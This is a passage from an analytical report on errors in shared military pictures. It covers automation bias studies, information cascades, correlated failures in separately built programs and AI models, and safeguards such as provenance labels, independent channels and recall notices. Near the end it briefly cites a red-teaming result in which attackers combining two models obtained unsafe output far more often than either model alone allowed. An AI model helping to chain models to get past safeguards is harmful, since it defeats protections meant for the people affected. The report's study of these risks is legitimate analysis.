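In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

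| Measure | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice when the advice was wrong (adjusted for background) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

The second row is the best measure of automation bias because it covers only the rounds in which the advice was wrong. In those rounds, the cadets made fewer than half as many errors as the young public. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, whether it was an AI or a human. The description had little effect on the young public.

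Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference in automation bias between the cadets and the public, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. The public's practice score was 52 per cent, barely better than guessing between the two possible answers. The difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, AI knowledge, age and sex. However, they ran the two surveys three years apart, and chatbots became widespread in between.

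Their interpretation of the third row as algorithm aversion, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias, is doubtful. The public's figure rests on 1,592 rounds, and the design would produce about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice in total (702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9). The figure therefore seems to include people who had no reason to switch because their first answer already matched the correct advice, so it does not show how often people rejected advice they needed.

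In two experiments for *Black Box Warfare* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of an AI targeting system and were more sceptical of AI than many critics had expected. Shereshevsky, who ran the experiments with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI. The difference was largest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, although Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

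People who approve fewer strikes on AI advice do not necessarily make fewer errors, and they may be more careful when they know that researchers are watching. A reader raised this doubt in a comment on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), which reprints the study's abstract, and pointed out that the paper itself mentions reports of Israeli operators approving targets from an AI system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of decisions made in seconds are probably wrong, so the field evidence is also disputed.

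In an Australian experiment, AI labels made no detectable difference to trainee officers' decisions, though the sample of 81 could have missed a small effect. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed the trainees video clips of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers. The trainees controlled a simulated gun and had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had correct AI labels on the people and objects, some had incorrect ones and some had none. The trainees seemed to trust their own eyes, which was reasonable because they could see whether the stranger held a rifle or a camera. An officer looking at a symbol for a column 40 kilometres away can't check it by eye.

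Senior officers' trust in AI also appears to be selective rather than blind. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at two US war colleges about imaginary AI systems with varying features. The officers trusted AI more when it was precise, served non-lethal purposes and remained under some human control, and when international bodies oversaw it. The survey measured the trust officers reported, which may differ from how they act when tired and on duty.

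Together, these experiments are evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically approve whatever a machine recommends. But all of them tested individuals for a short time, and in most, participants responded to one recommendation or label at a time. None tested a tired staff whose display had been accurate for weeks, the conditions under which errors of omission are most likely.

### How Patriot and Aegis crews were trained

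Training and standing orders can make crews more or less likely to trust a machine. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare two American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both can identify aircraft, choose targets and fire without human input, and both let a person stop an engagement. The two services taught crews to use these functions in very different ways.

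Army guidance in 2002 was for Patriot crews to fight in automatic mode by default, because ballistic missiles leave very little time to decide. Critics said the crews' training relied on rote drills and gave them little practice in judgement. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged trust in it. In some of the friendly-fire incidents of 2003, the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed its wrong identification, so the human approval that the rules required did not work as an independent check.

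The Navy gave people a larger role by having several qualified sailors help identify a contact, even when Aegis could do it automatically. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft might be faulty, but it also told crews to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and they had not received the correct reply.

The comparison shows that an armed force can build a preference for the machine or the human into its routines. The comparison cannot show which preference is safer, because there were few accidents and the two systems worked in different conditions.

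### Why agreement misleads

In the earlier example of five commanders, the shared picture correctly identifies a column of vehicles as hostile or friendly 98 per cent of the time. If hostile and friendly columns are equally common, the odds that a "hostile" label is right are 49 to 1. The odds stay the same when all five commanders read the screen and report a hostile column.

If five commanders have separate pictures, each wrong 5 per cent of the time, and a tenth of those errors are common to all five, the odds that they are right when they agree are about 158 to 1. If the errors were completely independent, the odds would be almost 2.5 million to 1. A general who hears "hostile" five times over the radio may not know which case applies, and the reports sound the same in each.

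Agreement among commanders can mislead even when each has his own evidence. People who decide in turn may start to follow earlier decisions and ignore their own evidence, which economists call an information cascade. Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, published models explaining this in 1992.

Suppose several brigade commanders must judge whether a river crossing is a real attack or a feint, and the two are equally likely. Each has a private report from his own scouts that is right two times in three. They announce their judgements one after another on the shared display, without giving reasons.

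1. The first commander's scouts report an attack, so he announces "attack". Everyone can infer what his scouts told him.
2. The second commander's scouts also report an attack, and he announces the same. If they had reported a feint, the two reports would have cancelled out, and we assume he would then have followed his own scouts.
3. The third commander's scouts report a feint. The first two reports each double the odds of an attack, and his own halves them, so the odds are 2 × 2 × ½ = 2 to 1 in favour of an attack. He announces "attack", although his own evidence points the other way.
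4. The fourth commander knows that the third would have said "attack" whatever his scouts had reported, so he learns nothing from him. He is in the same position and also says "attack". So does everyone after him.

A long row of matching judgements then rests on just two reports. The chance that both were wrong is ⅓ × ⅓ = 1/9, and the chance that both were right is 4/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases the two reports conflict and cancel out, and the next two commanders start afresh. The chance that a cascade is wrong, if one begins, is therefore (1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9), or 20 per cent.

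Adding more commanders doesn't reduce that figure. If eleven commanders instead showed one another their scouts' reports and went with the majority of those reports, they would be wrong only about 12 per cent of the time, and the risk would keep falling as more joined. The commanders in the cascade all behave sensibly, but the display shows them one another's conclusions without the evidence behind them.

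Cascades are also easy to break if people realise how little evidence supports them. Two reports give odds of only 4 to 1. A commander who has seen the crossing through his own drone, and is right nine times in ten, has odds of 9 to 1, so he has good reason to disagree with everyone before him. An error is more likely to persist if he treats ten matching judgements as ten separate reports.

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory with students in 1997. The experimenters chose one of two urns, one holding two light balls and one dark, the other two dark and one light. Each student drew a ball in private, then guessed aloud which urn it came from, having heard all the earlier guesses. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which they could have, and some of them led to the wrong urn. The students earned money for correct guesses, so they had a reason to think carefully. None of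 them had to contradict anyone of higher rank, so cascades might be more likely in a headquarters, where people may hesitate to contradict a superior.

### Seeing other people's estimates

Exchanging views can make a group agree more without making it more accurate. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and co-authors asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as the population density of Switzerland, and let them revise their answers several times. Only some of the students saw what others had estimated. Their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's average did not become reliably more accurate. A commander who saw only the final answers could mistake this agreement for strong evidence.

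Later work shows that the effect depends on who influences whom. Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found in 2017 that groups became more accurate when everyone had similar influence, partly because people with better estimates changed them less. When one central person influenced everyone else, the group tended to move towards that person's answer, whether or not it was right. Military staffs are usually closer to this centralised arrangement.

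A second person at the same screen does not necessarily help catch errors. In a flight simulation study that Skitka and colleagues published in 2000, two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow the automation's wrong instructions and to miss events it failed to announce. Training about automation bias reduced the wrong actions but not the missed events. Each member of a pair may watch less carefully because the other is watching too.

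### Do people use information about uncertainty?

If a display showed how uncertain each symbol was, officers might know when to doubt it. In 2006, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter had 30 instructor pilots fly a simulator in icy conditions with an aid that sometimes gave wrong advice. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence updated throughout the flight stalled less often and were more likely to reverse a wrong response than pilots who knew only its general reliability.

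Uncertainty doesn't have to be shown as a number. In 2002, Richard Finger and Ann Bisantz tested icons for contacts that might be hostile or friendly, which became less distinct as the identification became less certain. People who saw only these icons did at least as well as those who also saw probabilities. This is encouraging for maps, which would quickly become unreadable with a percentage beside every symbol.

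Knowing that an AI's output is uncertain helps users only if they have another source of information. In a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy, people predicted strangers' incomes with an AI's help. The AI's confidence scores helped them judge when to trust it, but did not make their final predictions more accurate, because they seldom had information the AI lacked. An officer who sees "tank, 55 per cent" and has no other sensor is in much the same position.

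Some people also ignore such information. In the nine-country survey, participants with below-average trust in AI paid little attention to whether the algorithm had been extensively tested. Those with higher trust followed the tested version considerably more often. More detail can also raise acceptance without improving decisions. The added detail made the Israeli participants as willing to approve strikes on AI advice as on human advice, but the published summaries contain no evidence on whether the extra approvals were justified.

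Adding an error margin to a confidence figure can also cause confusion. An article in Small Wars Journal suggests replacing "92% confident" with "92% confident with ±15% calibration error". Read literally, this gives a range of 77 to 107 per cent. The aim is sensible, since an officer should know how far to trust the percentage, but the article offers no test of whether anyone would understand the label.

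People can misread shaded areas that are meant to show uncertainty. American hurricane forecasts show a cone that widens with time because the storm's future path becomes less certain. In experiments by Ian Ruginski and colleagues in 2016, many people took the widening cone to mean that the storm itself would grow. An officer could similarly read a growing circle around a submarine's last known position as the area it is patrolling. People may also treat the edge as a firm boundary, even though a submarine will be outside a 95 per cent circle in one case out of 20.

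Fewer studies have tested labels that show how old data are, but a case from civil aviation shows how such labels can mislead. Some pilots receive cockpit weather maps that combine images from many ground radars, with a label giving the map's age. In 2012, the US National Transportation Safety Board warned that the age on the label was measured from when the combined map was made, and that the radar data in it could be 15 to 20 minutes older. It described two fatal crashes in which the pilots had such maps. A military picture that fuses many sources could have the same fault if it showed one age for the whole scene.

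### Realistic three-dimensional displays

In 2001, Mark St. John and colleagues found that three-dimensional views helped people understand the shape of objects and terrain, while flat views were better for judging where things were in relation to each other. Perspective makes distances along the line of sight hard to judge. An officer may therefore benefit from a three-dimensional scene when checking whether a ridge hides a patrol, but should probably measure the distance to the enemy on a flat map.

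People often choose realistic displays even when they perform worse with them. Smallman and St. John called this misplaced faith in realistic displays "naive realism". In later studies with weather maps, Hegarty and colleagues found that unnecessary detail slowed people down, yet many still asked for it.

In a 2001 experiment by Michelle Yeh and Christopher Wickens, 16 military personnel flew a simulated drone and searched for camouflaged targets, with markers pointing to some of them. The markers helped them find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from more important ones they didn't expect. When the markers were reliable, more realistic terrain made the participants rely on them more. That was useful, but it suggests that realistic scenery can increase trust in symbols drawn over it, even though realistic scenery is no evidence that a symbol is correct.

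These results support the concern that realism can raise confidence more than accuracy, but they are not conclusive because the studies used older graphics and small or civilian samples. A modern scene that officers can rotate freely may reduce the problem with distances, but its lifelike surfaces may make people trust it more.

### What sharing helps people notice

Sharing information can also make errors easier to find. In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies in which groups used a set of facts to choose the best option. Groups were eight times less likely to find the right answer when the crucial facts were divided among their members than when everyone had all of them. They also spent far more time on facts that everyone knew than on those that only one person knew. This is a strong argument for putting evidence into the common picture, because whatever stays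 outside it will get little attention.

A common picture also makes a discrepancy easier to recognise. In June 1980, officers were suspicious of mismatched missile counts because they expected the warning screens to agree. If each headquarters had kept its own kind of display, a difference might have seemed normal.

People may also interpret one picture differently, as with the twelve vehicles near the bridge. In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, US Army officer Richard Farnell attributes such disagreements to different assumptions, authority and incentives. In his example, an adversary closes an area of sea for three days. American staffs could see the same ships and still disagree about whether to enter the area, signal their presence outside it or apply pressure elsewhere. Farnell treats these differences mainly as a problem for leaders to resolve, but they can also protect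 a force. A naval officer may notice something an army officer would not, such as a supposed warship moving like a fishing boat.

Being watched may make people less willing to disagree. In another Modern War Institute essay, Jerae Perez, a US Army sergeant, describes a platoon leader whose drone video shows an empty tree line that headquarters' map marks as a likely enemy position. Perez argues that a leader who knows his superiors can see the same video will fear being wrong in front of them and wait for confirmation, though he cites no measurements. If he is right, the platoon leader may hold back the one observation that contradicts the map, and the confirmation he is waiting for may come from officers who have only the map.

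## Which safeguards limit the spread of an error, and what do they cost?

The platoon leader who sees an empty tree line can correct the shared map only if someone records his observation and compares it with the map. Some safeguards help expose errors this way. Others remove an error from the orders and lists that officers have already based on it. All of them use resources, usually time or staff.

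### Source, age and expiry date

The simplest safeguard is a provenance label on every item, showing where it came from, when someone observed it and how software has processed it since. The label helps an officer spot stale data, such as a nine-year-old record of a building, and avoid double counting two reports from one drone flight.

A printed map shows who produced it and how current its sources are, but producers of digital data have to add this information separately, as NATO (2016) pointed out in its rules for describing map data.

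NATO also has standards for labels on other data. Under STANAG 5636, it expects users and applications to use a common set of attributes to describe everything they post to a shared data space. STANAG 4774 covers the security label, and STANAG 4778 covers how a label is bound to its data. NATO's *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017) aims to keep that binding consistent throughout the information's life and across organisations. NATO also lists the labelling and binding standards for Federated Mission Networking, its framework for connecting allied networks.

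The labels are for finding data and controlling access to them, so a record can meet the standards and still be ten years out of date. ICSM's *class - CI_Date*, guidance for Australian and New Zealand mapping agencies, includes a field that would help, the date after which data are no longer considered valid. Labels can also lose detail when they move between formats. A profile that NATO (2022) published for one common map format uses a flat table with field names of at most ten characters, which leaves little room for a history such as "image from A, interpreted by B, confirmed by C".

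Entries with an expiry date need a rule for what happens when that date passes. Deleting expired entries would remove real threats from the map. It is safer to keep the symbol, change its appearance and bar it from target lists until someone has examined new evidence. The reviewer should extend the date only on the basis of a new observation. Otherwise an analyst can make a ten-year-old record look current by copying it.

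Periodic review mainly takes staff time. If a command keeps records on 50,000 fixed sites and each review takes half an hour, reviewing them all once a year takes 25,000 hours, or about 15 full-time analysts. Reviewing them every three months would take about 60 analysts. A command could reduce this work by frequently reviewing only the sites it might soon attack.

The labels also use capacity on a radio link. A 200-byte label on each of 1,000 tracks, sent every 12 seconds, needs about 133 kilobits per second. If the sender transmits each full label once and then only a four-byte reference to it, the regular load falls below 3 kilobits per second, but a unit that missed the first message cannot look up the reference. IANA, which keeps lists of internet codes, has registered a compact binary format for NATO's attributes. That format should reduce the load further.

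### Keeping disagreements visible

Fusion software normally combines conflicting reports into one answer. Covariance intersection, the cautious rule described earlier, avoids overstating how precise that answer is, but it still produces a single symbol. To keep a disagreement visible, the software has to store each source's judgement and mark the symbol when the judgements conflict. An officer who selects a building might then see "ammunition store (database, 2019)" beside "clinic (analyst, 2025)".

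Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe two systems that act on disagreement automatically. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled movable wing surfaces, and if their outputs differed too much, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red when two programs disagreed. A train can wait safely at a red signal, but a ship that may be under missile attack has no equally safe option. In a headquarters, a disagreement can usually only prompt someone to check again.

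Warning marks take up commanders' attention. If 5 per cent of 2,000 symbols are in conflict, the map carries 100 marks, and an opponent can add more with decoys to make commanders hesitate. Designers could mark only conflicts that would change a decision, such as whether a unit is friendly or hostile, and leave out others, such as whether a truck has six wheels or eight. The experiments on uncertainty displays suggest that even these marks help mainly when the officer has another source to consult.

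### An independent channel for grave decisions

An independent channel can provide another source to check the shared picture against. It uses none of the same sensors, data or processing, so an error in the picture should not also appear in the channel.

The best-known example is the American rule for nuclear missile warning, which officials call dual phenomenology. Satellites detect the infrared heat of a rocket's exhaust, and ground radars later detect the missile itself. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, explains how US Strategic Command applied the rule in a 2011 instruction that may since have been replaced. Operators first had to distinguish a possible launch from background such as the aurora or sun glare. They then judged whether it threatened American interests and notified the command centres. According to the instruction, operators can reduce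 false reports but "never" eliminate them.

Using two kinds of sensor matters because the same glare could mislead two infrared satellites. The instruction also describes having two satellites watch one area from different angles as useful, but this mainly improves the estimate of where the missile is and where it is going.

Suppose the satellites produce one false launch a week, and each time the radar has a 1 in 10,000 chance of separately producing a matching false track. Both would be wrong together about once in 190 years. Now suppose that one false launch in 1,000 comes from something both channels share, such as the computer that combines their data. Both would then be wrong together about once in 17 years, and the shared source would account for about 90% of that risk. In 1979 the false attack was in such a computer, so NORAD's staff had to contact the radar sites directly.

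The rule also makes it easier to miss a real attack. If each kind of sensor detects 95 per cent of launches and the two miss independently, only about 90 per cent of launches will register on both. Waiting for the radar also takes time, and the radar may not detect some weapons in time. According to the Mitchell Institute (2022), an American air-power think tank, China and Russia are fielding low-flying hypersonic missiles that US ground radars cannot track early enough to give warning. The institute wants satellites in several kinds of orbit, which would improve coverage but would not by itself provide a second kind of sensor.

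A status light can hide such gaps. Under the 2011 instruction, a warning system counted as "green" if it covered at least 75 per cent of the threat area. A commander who saw two green lights could not assume that both systems covered the place the missile came from.

For a target on the ground, the second channel has to provide information about the specific fact in doubt. Radar can confirm that a building stands at the right coordinates, but not that it is a clinic. Daytime drone video or a health ministry's list of clinics might confirm that. Checking a list takes minutes, while a new drone flight may take hours and leave another place unobserved.

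### Local pictures

A unit can keep a local picture, built only from its own sensors and reports, and compare it with the shared one. The American system for warning troops of shorter-range missiles had a similar arrangement in 2011. Hayes describes ground stations in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan that received data directly from up to three satellites, processed it themselves and could pass warnings straight into Link 16. An error at the central processing site in Colorado would not have affected the stations' calculations, but an error in a satellite would have reached both the stations and the central site.

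The comparison works only if the shared tracks stay out of the local picture. If the software fills gaps in the local picture with shared data, the two will agree there because they contain the same data. The comparison also covers only what the unit can observe.

Frequent comparisons produce false alerts. A company that compares each of 50 objects in view once a minute makes 3,000 comparisons an hour. If 1 per cent wrongly show a mismatch, its soldiers get 30 false alerts an hour. Requiring three mismatches in a row would remove nearly all of these if they are random, but it would delay real alerts by two minutes. A persistent error, such as the misaligned radar's 800-metre offset, would still trigger an alert.

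Someone at headquarters must be responsible for answering when a unit reports a difference. A commander could also make "I see nothing there" a routine message, so that a platoon leader who sends it doesn't seem to be challenging his superiors. These safeguards require staff and equipment, and they bring back the old danger of conflicting pictures, in which one unit sees an aircraft as friendly and another sees it as hostile. While the pictures conflict, a sensible rule is to hold fire if either one shows the contact as friendly, unless the unit is already under attack. However, an enemy who can imitate a friendly aircraft would benefit from this rule.

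### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Running several different AI models is an attractive safeguard because it needs no new sensors. The idea comes from N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system takes the majority answer. If each of three programs fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, at least two fail on about three inputs in a million.

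Knight and Leveson tested that assumption on a simple anti-missile system. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that examined simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

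Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The researchers calculated that if the programs failed independently, two or more would fail together in about 126 of a million cases. This actually happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of them eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs, because careful people working separately had found the same parts of the problem difficult. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, for example, more than one student forgot that the point from which they measured the angle could lie between the other two. Programs from both universities had some of the same faults, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the shared ones.

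The result was controversial. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused some supporters of the method of misrepresenting their work. They had tested small programs for one problem, and they claimed only that the method may be less reliable than it would be if the programs failed independently.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption that systems fail independently when failures must be extremely rare. To be 95 per cent confident that joint failures occur less than once in a million cases, a tester needs about three million cases without one. Showing that they occur less than once in a billion cases takes about three billion.

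Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 combinations produced a program that passed all 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 cases in a million, compared with a prediction of 115. Using tools from different companies often made no difference. In 158 pairs from different tools, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of these pairs they failed on exactly the same cases. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake of calculating the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

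Majority voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. One bad program inflates the first figure, because it accounts for more than half of all the single programs' failures. Of the 17,296 groups, 11,844 never failed. The others failed on an average of about 416 cases each, close to the maximum of 419, so nearly all the remaining failures probably came from the shared mistake and not from faults peculiar to one program, which voting had removed.

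### Choosing different AI models

Language models also shared many errors in the tests described earlier, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

A model's confidence is not a reliable guide to whether its answer is right, either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared one OpenAI model with three Anthropic models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of them wrong, and when models from the two companies gave the same wrong answer, they tended to give it with high confidence. The sample is too small to show how common this is.

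A command might use one model to check another, but the checker tends to accept mistakes it would make itself. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, each overrated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that tests of diversity can also mislead a buyer, because when all the models compared are alike, their shared errors can look like the effect of hard questions. The buyer should therefore include some very different models in the test, even if he does not plan to buy them. Tieman and Markou add that the test should compare whole set-ups, including each model's instructions, memory and tools.

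Developers could also train models as a set so that they seldom all fail on the same case. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) develops a theory of how to do this, but the work has not yet shown that such training would help with camouflaged tanks.

A person who has not seen the model's answer may give a better second opinion than another model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the combined forecasts of a human community had an error score of 0.084 (0 is perfect), against 0.161 for the best language model. A single tired officer might do worse than a forecast that combines many people's judgements.

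As Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes, writing several versions of a program used to multiply the cost by the number of versions, but language models have made it much cheaper. Running three vision models on every video still takes roughly three times as much computing as running one, and someone has to decide what to do when the models disagree. The second and third models may also be less accurate than the first. Using diverse models is worthwhile because it helps guard against errors peculiar to one model, but it cannot replace a different source of evidence.

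### Recalling a corrected entry

When an analyst corrects an entry, the software should send a recall notice to the people responsible for every document that officers based on it. It can find these documents only if each order, target list and summary stores the identifier and version of every entry it uses. Recipients must confirm that they have acted on the notice. The notice must also specify whether the object has moved or was never there.

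In 2011, according to Hayes, a missile-warning station that released a false report had to send a cancellation message immediately and announce it in a voice conference. If a missile had received two track numbers by mistake, the station cancelled one of them. Staff called on the conference participants one by one. When someone did not answer, the caller said "Nothing Heard", and staff normally tried to reach them on another line. If a fault kept producing false reports, the station could disconnect itself until the fault was repaired.

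That procedure deals with a known list of recipients within minutes of the error. But the record of a building may have spread for years. If it appears in 40 documents that each went to 25 people, one correction produces up to 1,000 notices. Even if 95 per cent of 1,000 recipients confirm promptly, someone still has to telephone the other 50. The software should first notify those who can still stop an attack, and later those who received old briefings.

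Recall has the same gaps as the linked documents described earlier, and it cannot stop a missile already in flight. An enemy could also forge a recall notice to remove a real rocket launcher from every target list. Headquarters therefore need to verify who sent a notice, and the software should suspend the entry instead of deleting it. These precautions add some delay, and a mistaken recall can still shield a real threat for a while.

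### When data links fail

If jamming or an attack cuts the links, the shared picture can stop updating while still looking complete. The display should then mark the areas it has lost contact with, stop moving old symbols forward after a set time, and switch to the local picture.

In the warning system Hayes describes, messages travelled along two routes at once, a fast one for everyday use and a slower one more likely to survive an attack. The receiving centre discarded the second copy so that one event did not appear as two. It also kept track of how old messages were. Theatre stations had to report any loss of capability they expected to last more than two minutes, so that users knew the picture was incomplete. If data lines or the central computers failed, sensor crews read their reports aloud in a fixed format.

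Reporting contacts by voice is much slower than sending them as data. If one contact takes 20 seconds to read, a list of 200 takes 67 minutes, and most of the moving contacts will have changed position by then. Crews therefore have to limit voice reports to the most dangerous contacts, and they need regular practice, which takes time from other training.

Reconnecting can also introduce errors, because delayed messages may arrive after newer ones. As with the reports of the destroyed bridge, the software has to compare the times of observation, which works only if the units' clocks agree.

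### A clinic recorded as an ammunition store

Suppose analysts recorded a building as an ammunition store in 2019. The soldiers left in 2023, and a clinic moved in a year later. In 2026 a military staff puts the building on a list of 1,000 targets, much as happened with the school at Minab.

1. The record expires every two years, so an analyst should have noticed the clinic at the 2025 review. But if the office was short of people, someone may have extended every date at once.
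2. Another analyst recorded the clinic in a second database. A link between the databases would show the conflict, unless her coordinates are 60 metres off and the software treats the clinic as a different building.
3. An automatic check against public maps might find it. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope for such checks, with people reviewing the anomalies. A clinic that appears on no public map would pass unnoticed.
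4. Two vision models examine a recent image. Both see a large flat roof with vans outside, and both call it a storehouse.
5. A drone crew filming at midday would see patients arriving on foot and no guards. At night they would see only the building. If they already know its label, they may take the vans for ammunition transports.
6. A patrol nearby would know about the clinic, but on the first day of an air campaign there may be no friendly troops within 500 kilometres.
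7. An analyst corrects the record an hour before the aircraft take off. A recall notice can still stop the strike if the mission file is linked to the record. If the file contains only coordinates, the software may not find it.

The automatic check could also fail by producing too many alerts. Suppose it flags 200 of the 1,000 targets and only five of these are civilian buildings, so 39 of every 40 alerts are false. Investigating them all at half an hour each would take 100 hours, and officers short of time may begin to close alerts unread, including the one for the clinic. A stricter threshold might flag only 40 targets, four of them civilian. That would reduce the work to 20 hours and make one alert in ten correct, but the fifth civilian building would get no alert.

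Matei and Reed describe a design in which people regularly review how accurate the alerts are and adjust the thresholds. A command could also require anyone who dismisses an alert about a building to give their name and a written reason. This would take about a minute each time and make it harder to dismiss 200 alerts at once.

Safeguards can share a cause of failure, so having several may protect less than it seems to. If three safeguards each catch an error 70 per cent of the time and fail independently, the error gets past all three only 2.7 per cent of the time. If they tend to fail together, for example because a rushed staff neglects all three on the same day, that figure could approach 30 per cent.

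### Checks when time is short

Many officers would object that a force under attack has no time for such checks, and that delay also kills people. Matei and Reed cite a simulation at West Point in which AI aids cut the time between detecting a target and firing at it from 11.0 to 7.7 minutes. A check that took 3.3 minutes would cancel that gain. The simulation was an academic exercise, but checking does conflict with speed, and a rule requiring every check for every decision would get soldiers killed.

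The checks should therefore depend on how much time a decision allows and how much harm a mistake would do.

- A ship's crew with 40 seconds before a missile hits can't start a new investigation. Their protection has to come from work done earlier, such as testing transponders, loading current codes and agreeing on safe routes for friendly aircraft.
- A mobile rocket launcher may leave within minutes. If such launchers stay for 30 minutes on average and can leave at any moment, a five-minute check gives this one about a 15 per cent chance of escaping. A look at the latest image and the positions of friendly troops is usually worth that risk, but waiting three hours for another drone is not.
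- A building will still be there in the afternoon. A half-hour check costs the staff some work but seldom costs the force the target, so a new observation and an independent channel should be compulsory before a strike.

American missile warning already sets different standards for different threats. Hayes explains that commanders threatened by shorter-range missiles chose "assured" warning, which puts speed first and accepts more false reports. For nuclear warning, the instruction requires unambiguous information, although the two systems share satellites and ground stations. The difference makes sense because a false alarm about a shorter-range missile sends soldiers to a shelter for a few minutes, while a false nuclear warning could start a nuclear war. A commander who wanted to use the fast warning to justify a counter-attack would need better evidence.

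A weakness of this approach is that people in a hurry will call everything urgent. In peacetime, operators of the theatre system had to take two separate actions to release a warning, which guarded against accidental releases. The site commander could reduce this to one action in a crisis or war, when an accidental warning could do more harm. To prevent similar exceptions for strikes, the rules should classify decisions by the target and whether it can move. A commander's wish to hit 1,000 sites on the first day does not make a building that has stood for ten years an urgent target. If soldiers are under fire from the building, the decision is urgent, but they also have fresh evidence of how it is being used.

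| Safeguard | Errors it can stop | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Source, age and expiry date on every item | Stale records, copies counted as separate reports | Analysts' time for reviews, some radio capacity |
| Visible disagreements | Correct minority reports lost in fusion, wrong identities | Crowded displays, hesitation, openness to decoys |
| Independent channel | Errors in shared sensors, data or processing | Delay, extra sensors, more missed attacks if both channels must agree |
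| Local pictures | Fusion and distribution errors about objects a unit can observe | Staff, equipment, false alerts, conflicting pictures |
| Diverse AI models | Mistakes peculiar to one model | More computing, possibly weaker models, time to settle disagreements |
| Recall notices | Corrected errors that remain in orders and lists | Record-keeping, many notices, risk of forged or mistaken recalls |
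| Stricter checks for graver decisions | Unverified entries that lead to irreversible acts | Delay, staff, disputes over what is urgent |
| Fallback for failed links | Frozen pictures that look current, duplicate or late messages | Spare equipment, training, less detail |

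## How can a shared picture be tested, and who is responsible for its errors?

An armed force can test its safeguards by putting a false entry into the shared picture during an exercise and tracking what happens to it. Engineers more often test the parts separately, such as a vision model on labelled images, a fusion rule on simulated tracks and a language model on sample reports. The parts can all pass these tests and still produce a wrong picture together.

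### Why parts that pass can produce a wrong picture

Suppose that launchers and combine harvesters are equally common in an area, and a vision model's "launcher" labels are right 80 per cent of the time. The vision model passes its test because the contract required 80 per cent. The fusion rule passes because it combines independent reports correctly. The language model passes because its summaries match the fused picture.

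Two drones running this model then film the same harvester, and both label it a launcher. The fusion rule counts the labels as independent evidence and raises the probability of a launcher to 94 per cent, and the summary reports a launcher confirmed by two drones. But if the second drone's model repeats the first one's mistakes, the correct figure is still 80 per cent. An engineer who rechecked the three parts would find nothing to repair, because the fault is the assumption that the two labels are independent, which nobody tested.

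*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) explains why AI agents make this problem harder. Testing in stages works if each part behaves much the same inside the system as it did alone, and if engineers know how the parts affect one another. When agents work together, one agent's output becomes the next one's input, and nobody can specify that input in advance. The paper cites an experiment in which attackers got unsafe output from a combination of two models 43 per cent of the time, although each model alone complied with less than 3 per cent of such requests. The experiment involved a deliberate attack rather than an accident in a headquarters, but it shows that combining two safe models can produce an unsafe system.

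Single parts are still worth testing. These tests take few resources and can reveal basic faults, such as a vision model that cannot recognise a truck, before a dozen headquarters are assembled for a larger test.

### Planting an error in an exercise

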